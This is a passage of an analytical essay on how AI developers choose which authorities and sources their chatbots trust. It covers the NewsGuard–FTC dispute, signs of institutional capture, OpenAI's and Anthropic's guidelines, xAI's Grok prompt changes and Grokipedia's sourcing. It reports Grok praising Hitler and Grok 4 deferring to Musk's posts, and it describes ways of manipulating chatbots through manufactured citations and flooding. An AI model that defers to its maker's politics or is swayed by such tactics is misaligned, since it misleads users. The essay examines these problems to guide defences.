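NewsGuard sells its ratings to consumers and advertisers, as Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) notes. It also licenses ratings and a catalogue of false claims to AI companies, which can use them to filter search results or check answers. Microsoft used NewsGuard's data in its Bing chatbot in 2023. The sites NewsGuard rates do not pay for their ratings, so NewsGuard avoids the conflict of interest that distorted credit ratings.

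NewsGuard has a different conflict of interest, because it sells a remedy for the problem its chatbot audits report. A high failure rate helps advertise that remedy, so readers have reason to look closely at choices that raise the rate, such as including prompts that simulate a propagandist. The regular audits also draw on the same catalogue of false claims that NewsGuard licenses, so a chatbot company that bought the catalogue could do better on the audits without becoming more accurate about anything else. None of this means the audits are wrong, and NewsGuard would lose customers if other researchers repeatedly found its figures false.

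### Federal pressure on NewsGuard's customers

In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology companies accusing NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The same month Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. He later said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". The FTC later demanded records from NewsGuard about its ratings (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*).

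| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 20, 2025 | The FTC demands records on NewsGuard's ratings, methods, communications and staff, going back to 2018 |
| January 16, 2026 | NewsGuard, having handed over more than 41,000 pages, asks the FTC to cancel the demand |
| February 6, 2026 | NewsGuard sues the FTC |
| March 2026 | The FTC refuses to cancel the demand |
| April 2026 | The FTC settles with three advertising companies and drops the demand, and a judge denies NewsGuard an injunction |

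By then the FTC had already approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that effectively prevented Omnicom from using NewsGuard. The April settlement extended nearly identical conditions to Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. These companies may not direct an advertiser's money according to views about the accuracy of news reporting or a site's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. That wording restricts the use of any company that rates accuracy, including a conservative competitor to NewsGuard.

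The FTC's best argument concerns competition. These companies were five of the six traditional advertising giants, so if they all avoided the same sites because of a shared list, a low-rated site would have few other ways to reach large advertisers. Agreements between competitors to refuse business can be illegal. The settlement still lets each advertiser choose for itself. The FTC told the court that its investigation was not retaliation and that NewsGuard had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026).

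NewsGuard argues that the FTC is violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. It says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. *A First Amendment Win*, from the free-market R Street Institute, makes the strongest case for this view. It cites a Supreme Court ruling that officials may not use their regulatory power to make third parties suppress speech the officials dislike, and it cites Ferguson's public threats as evidence of motive. In a similar case, a court found that the FTC had probably retaliated against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog.

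The complaint of bias is hard to assess from the scores alone. If conservative sites scored lower on average, the raters might be biased, the sites might publish more false stories, or both. A better test would be to remove the outlets' names from a sample of articles and have raters with different politics judge them, though they would often recognise an outlet by its style. Even clear evidence of bias would not settle the legal dispute, because the First Amendment protects biased opinions too.

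The two sides also disagree about what dropping the demand meant. R Street called the move a victory for NewsGuard. NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had greatly widened the retaliation, because more agencies could no longer buy its ratings freely. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to one of its lawyers, and left the company free to ask again. She did not rule on whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, and on June 30, 2026, it asked the appeals court to reverse the decision, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026).

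The FTC has also investigated the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, medical bodies that support gender-affirming care. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reports that a judge paused both investigations in May 2026, finding that both organisations were likely to prove retaliation. A chatbot might well consult either one on a contested medical question.

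In NewsGuard's case, officials could restrict the companies that relied on its ratings, so they did not need to change the ratings themselves. They could do the same to an AI developer. If the developer stopped using a rater under that pressure, its AI system might give different answers even though the ratings had not changed.

### Telling capture from honest disagreement

An outsider usually sees only an authority's verdict, which could result from capture, an honest disagreement or new evidence. A sign of capture is useful only if it is more common among captured bodies than among honest ones:

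odds of capture after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign, if captured) ÷ P(sign, if honest)

Suppose one research institute in ten is captured, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If 90% of captured institutes and 45% of honest ones take money from a foreign government, learning about the money doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If 30% of captured institutes but only 1% of honest ones secretly write letters for that government, discovering a letter raises the original odds to 30 to 9, or 77%. The numbers are invented, but they show why secretly doing a donor a favor should be much stronger evidence of capture than taking its money.

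Outsiders can often see some signs of whether a body has been captured. These include who funds it and whether they can take the money back, who can vote and how members qualify, and whether the body publishes reasons that others can check. Other signs are how it treats people who disagree, and whether a new verdict followed new evidence or a change in funding, membership or official threats.

| Sign | Institute of Turkish Studies | Genocide scholars' association | NewsGuard |
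| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Mainly an endowment from Turkey, which could withdraw it | Members pay dues | Consumers, advertisers and technology companies |
| Who decides | Its director and board | Any paid-up member who votes | Its own staff |
| Published reasons | Lowry published his arguments but hid his work for the embassy | A resolution with sources, but no record of who voted | Criteria and reviews of individual sites |
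| Treatment of dissent | The chairman resigned, under pressure by his account | Critics say there was too little debate | Outlets can publicly contest their ratings |
| Outside interference | A ghost-written letter and an alleged threat to funding | Fake members, but only after the vote | A demand for records and limits on its customers |

The evidence of capture is strongest for the institute, but it concerns the director's secret work and Quataert's removal, not every grant. The association was poorly protected against capture, but there is no good evidence that anyone exploited this. For NewsGuard, the public record contains much clearer evidence of official pressure than of bias in the ratings.

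The American Historical Association has rules that would make some of these signs easier to read. Its *Business Meeting Details* says that the council can veto a resolution but must publish its reasons. If the council declines to accept a resolution but doesn't veto it, the full membership votes within 90 days, and both sides get an equal chance to make their case. When the council vetoed a resolution in January 2025 condemning the destruction of schools and universities in Gaza, members knew who had made the decision and the reason given, which was that the resolution fell outside the association's purposes.

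A justified change of mind should be backed by evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the outcome. Historians who rejected Yugoslavia's inflated death toll for Jasenovac could point to lists of named victims. Lowry said he would change his mind if he saw proof from the Ottoman archives, but he did not explain why the German and Austrian reports were not enough.

A captured body can imitate most of these signs. The administrators of the Croatian Wikipedia held elections, and any institute can publish footnotes. A record of verdicts that hurt the body's funders is harder to fake, because the funders have to accept real harm to their interests. Quataert's review was such a verdict, and what happened to him afterwards is better evidence about the institute than its brochure.

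## What AI developers can do instead of deferring

A developer that distrusts outside bodies can train its models to weigh the evidence themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should handle disputed questions, and neither company asks its models to simply obey an authority. But somebody still has to decide which evidence and sources are good.

### "Reliable sources" in OpenAI's Model Spec

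OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 has a section called "Assume an objective point of view" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI describes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as euthanasia, it should normally give context without taking a side. Where there are several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

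That section gives nobody the job of deciding which sources are reliable. How widely a claim is accepted can also differ from how well the evidence supports it. Many people accepted Yugoslavia's inflated death toll for Jasenovac, and flooding can make a claim look widely accepted without adding any evidence for it. OpenAI does want the model to state clearly that genocide is wrong. However, people who deny the Srebrenica genocide mostly dispute whether the killings were genocide, and to answer that question the model must again choose sources.

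TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quoted the same phrase about reliable sources from an earlier version. OpenAI has revised the rulebook at least three times since October 2025, so the wording may have changed again. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). NewsGuard had exploited chatbots' weakness in handling such premises when it asked them why Zelensky had banned Truth Social.

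The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, including honesty and transparency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept objectivity as a firmer requirement. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. In one new example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still report what both supporters and critics think of it. That keeps the user's politics from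 skewing the answer, but it doesn't help the model recognise a captured source. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully follow the document.

OpenAI has tried to share some of this authority with the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they disagreed. A survey is a poor way to learn whether a medical journal or a news site is accurate, though it is a sensible way to learn what people want from a chatbot.

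### Evidence and official bodies in Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

Anthropic argues that relying on a doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything is healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Anthropic is writing about people who rely on AI, but this would also be a good standard for an AI that relies on other sources. A model that trusted the Croatian Wikipedia in 2019 because of the name "Wikipedia" would not have met it.

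If Claude follows this approach, capturing a health agency becomes less useful, because the model can reach a different conclusion from the agency's, but manufacturing evidence becomes more useful. A model told to look at evidence could be swayed by material like the Hanover Institute's unsigned reports, which include statistics and footnotes. Persistent users can also exploit a model's permission to disagree with official bodies, as when a user talked Grok 4 out of the courts' findings on Srebrenica.

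Anthropic also leaves open how Claude should tell whether a question is settled. It asks Claude to give multiple perspectives on political topics that lack empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate throughout. A lobby that cannot win an argument may therefore still benefit from making a consensus look disputed.

Some of the missing detail could come in separate guidelines. Anthropic says it might issue advice on, for example, how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and that it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. A secret rule is harder for lobbyists to exploit because they can't see which sources count most. But outsiders can't check it for bias either, and they would be most likely to notice a mistake about a country or profession that Anthropic's staff don't know well.

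### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

When Congress removed credit ratings from financial rules, regulators had to find another way to judge whether a bond was safe. A developer that stops deferring to outside bodies must also find a replacement for their judgment. The main objection is that the developer's own staff then become the authority. An attacker has to influence only one company instead of several institutions, the company's owner can do so without lobbying, and any change reaches all of the company's users at once.

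xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has provided the best-documented test. Its chatbot Grok works from a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Users and journalists found several politically important changes in 2025.

| 2025 | What happened | xAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | The prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An executive blamed an employee who had not sought approval, and xAI removed the line |
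| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing its prompts |
| Early July | The prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then praised Hitler | xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, and later blamed outdated instructions that an update had activated for 16 hours |
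| Mid-July | Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts when users asked for its opinion on contested subjects | xAI told it not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

In the last incident, by xAI's account, nobody had told Grok 4 to consult Musk. The model generated the argument that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for those of its maker. Discouraging it from relying on the press did not stop it from deferring to an authority.

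The New York Times later asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By July 11, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, while its answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The result suggests that a developer can shift a model's politics within weeks, but not always in the intended direction.

xAI's history shows how few people need to be involved in changing how an AI system behaves. The company attributed two of the four incidents to insiders who acted without permission. This history is weak evidence about what other developers would do, because Musk is an unusually outspoken owner, and it doesn't show outsiders successfully lobbying the company. Publishing the prompts afterwards was a real improvement because it let outsiders read the July instructions, but a developer that made the same change through training would leave no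 such instructions to find.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them, so one company controls the encyclopedia, its author and its editor. Like Ruwiki, Grokipedia took many of its articles from Wikipedia. The copied articles carry a notice of Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence, so researchers can separate them from the articles that Grok rewrote.

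*What did Elon change?* (2025), by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compares the sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Triedman had copied 99.8% of Grokipedia in its first few days, according to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*. Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's, cited twice as many sources, and drew more on academic, government and user-generated material. Grokipedia articles without the Creative Commons notice were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. The two researchers conclude that Grokipedia has largely lifted its guardrails on sources, according to eNCA's *Musk's Grokipedia leans on 'questionable' sources, study says*.

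Press coverage concentrated on the worst examples. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* lists 42 citations to the white nationalist forum Stormfront, 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars and 100 to the anti-vaccine site LifeSiteNews, a total of 176 out of roughly 43 million. The larger problem is the 2.6 million citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly. They make up 6.0% of the total, twice the share on the English Wikipedia.

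Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list of sources is somewhat circular, especially since the list is part of the dispute. DiResta says that Larry Sanger and other conservatives want Wikipedia to abolish what Sanger calls its "source blacklists". An encyclopedia written by people who rejected the list would score badly on it even if they were right to reject it. The Cornell researchers therefore also used ratings compiled by other academics, and again found that Grokipedia relied too much on poor sources. Some of those raters may share the Wikipedians' outlook, but the second test makes it harder to blame the result on Wikipedia's list alone.

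A later study by two Dublin universities found a more selective pattern. The researchers compared nearly 18,000 of the English Wikipedia's most-edited pages with Grokipedia's versions, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Many of Grokipedia's versions were close to the originals, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. Someone who read a few articles at random could easily miss this, as could a reader of the Croatian Wikipedia.

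Other companies' chatbots also use Grokipedia, so xAI's choices can affect people who have never used Grok. In January 2026 The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects such as Iran's paramilitary forces and the historian Richard Evans. Anthropic's Claude had cited it too. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked it directly to repeat well-known falsehoods. The test was small, but its results fit the evidence on data voids, because a very large encyclopedia is most likely to have one of the few matching pages when the subject is obscure.

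### The US government as a customer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and are ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the developer broke these terms, the developer may have to pay for removing the system.

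Here too, nobody has the job of deciding what counts as reliable information. In practice, the agencies that buy the models will judge compliance. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and no example from the right, so developers can guess which complaints are more likely to lose them a contract.

Still, a government may reasonably refuse to pay for a model that distorts history. The order covers only what agencies buy, lets developers meet part of it by disclosing documents such as their system prompts, and requires neutrality from conservative developers too. It would matter more to the public if companies changed the model they sell to everyone in order to keep the government as a customer.

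It is hard to tell how far this has happened, because developers were already responding to the same criticism. In his order, Trump complains of a chatbot that would not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI had put almost the same question in its Model Spec months earlier, with "Yes" as the correct answer. Public ridicule seems to have been enough to prompt that change. Developers that decide for themselves what is neutral should expect such pressure from every government that buys their products.

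### The case for deference

Authorities often know things that a model cannot find out. The judges who ruled on Srebrenica heard witnesses testify under cross-examination. A model can check whether a judgment's reasoning is consistent, but it can't question the witnesses.

Suppose an authority is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, a model judging alone is right about 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the authority will be right in 77% of those disagreements. Because the authority is more accurate, a model that overruled it whenever they disagreed would be right less often than one that deferred.

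If capture has cut the authority's accuracy to 60% on one subject, the model will be right in 79% of their disagreements on that subject. An authority's good general record is therefore a poor reason to trust it on a question that somebody has paid to influence. The calculation also overstates the model's accuracy if the model learned the authority's mistakes from its training data.

Deference is also predictable. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to rules, but accepts that clear rules are more transparent and make a model harder to manipulate. It thinks they make most sense when mistakes would be severe or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A rule to treat the final findings of international courts as settled would meet both conditions. Polite pressure for "balance" could not then make a model present the Srebrenica genocide as one opinion among several.

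The experience of xAI supports another argument for deference, which is that it restrains the developer. If a company promises to follow the courts on genocide, anyone can check its chatbot's answers against the judgments. If it promises only to weigh the evidence, its owner's opinions can affect the weighing and nobody outside the company can prove it. Deference protects users from the owner's influence only if the company cannot easily change which authority it follows, and deferring to a court that publishes its reasons is much better than deferring to an association whose voters nobody can identify.

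### Asking several authorities

A developer could make an attack harder by consulting several bodies and following the majority. Suppose each has a 20% chance of capture on some question, and every captured body gives the same false verdict. With three independent bodies, the majority is wrong if exactly two are captured or if all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

With five bodies, the chance falls to 5.8%. But this works only if they reach their verdicts separately. If one of three bodies copies another, those two always form a majority, and the risk returns to 20%.

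| Bodies consulted | Chance of a captured majority |
| --- | --- |
| One | 20% |
| Three, all independent | 10.4% |
| Three, one of which copies another | 20% |
| Five, all independent | 5.8% |
| Five, one of which copies another | 10.4% |
| Five, two of which copy the same third | 20% |

Sources often copy one another. The Pravda network's sites repeat Telegram posts, and Grokipedia's adapted articles repeat Wikipedia, so a chatbot that cites both encyclopedias may really be relying on one source. Blocking domains removes some known copies before sources are counted, but respectable sources copy too. Many newspapers, for example, print the same agency report.

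Institutions can also fail together without copying each other. The SEC's old requirement of good ratings from two agencies was an early version of this remedy, but it gave little protection in the 2000s because the agencies depended on fees from the same banks. A government that pressures one institution may also pressure others. If that raises each one's chance of capture to 60%, a majority of three is captured 64.8% of the time, so relying on three is worse than relying on one.

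Developers can look for copying by comparing sources' mistakes. Independent sources often agree on a correct date, so that agreement is little evidence of copying. But if two sources gave 2021 as the deadline for AGRA's goals, which was originally 2020, they would probably have a source in common. The developer should then count them as one source.

### Reading the reasons behind a verdict

A model could also weigh the reasons that a body publishes instead of only counting its verdict. This would have helped with the genocide scholars' resolution on Gaza, because outsiders can check its arguments even though they cannot check who voted. Weighing reasons also gives honest institutions an incentive to explain their verdicts, and makes an unexplained verdict from a captured institution less valuable.

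A model may mistake the appearance of evidence for evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding quotations and statistics to a page can win it more space in an AI answer, so a developer that rewards pages for giving reasons will get more footnotes, whether or not they support the claims. The model therefore has to follow each important citation and check that the source supports the claim, as the Wikipedia volunteer DocTree did with the article on CyberSafe. These checks take more searches and computing, so a developer might reserve them for questions where somebody has an obvious interest in the answer.

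Some manipulation would survive even this. When World Bank staff raised China's ranking, they chose a law that experts interpreted in different ways, so their published reasoning looked defensible. A list of reasons also doesn't show what the body has left out, so a model would have to search separately for dissent. It would have to discount that dissent too if a single sponsor paid for all of it.

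### Waiting before accepting a change

Carlini and colleagues recommended a delay for Wikipedia snapshots, and the same approach could work for search. When an authority changes its verdict, a developer would keep using the previous one for a while.

Most changes are legitimate, and a delay holds those back too. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes are malicious and volunteers would eventually revert all 20. If a one-day wait catches 90% of them, as Carlini and colleagues estimated for the English Wikipedia, it stops 18 malicious changes and delays 980 legitimate ones by a day. The wait is worthwhile if repeating one malicious change does more harm than delaying about 54 legitimate updates. That may well be true of a politician's biography, but not of a warning that a medicine is contaminated. The developer could exempt urgent safety notices, but attackers would then have a reason to disguise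 their changes as warnings.

A short wait also doesn't protect against capture. The World Bank took more than three years to correct China's rank, and Croatian Wikipedians complained for over a decade before the administrators lost control. For institutions like these, it makes more sense to ask what prompted a change of verdict. A chatbot should adopt a court's reversal after new testimony sooner than an institute's reversal after a change in funding. While it waits, it can tell the user that the verdict changed recently and give both versions.

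### Telling the user whose verdict it is

The easiest remedy is to name the authority in the answer. "The World Bank ranked China 78th" is more careful than "China ranked 78th", and it remained true after the correction. Readers who know something about the source can discount it, and researchers can trace a false claim to its origin.

Naming a source helps less if the reader doesn't recognise it. Few people would recognise the Hanover Institute, so an answer that cites it should add that it works for the Israeli government. Drop Site asked chatbots about PaxPoint and found that they don't do this consistently. A familiar name can also mislead, since "according to Wikipedia" would have made Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac sound more trustworthy than it was.

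Most answers also come without a citation. When a model answers from its training data, it usually has no record of which page a fact came from, and if a user asks for a source, it may name one it never learned from. For contested questions, a developer could require the model to search first and to flag any answer for which it finds no support. That would bring back the risks of retrieval, but users could at least see which page the model had relied on.
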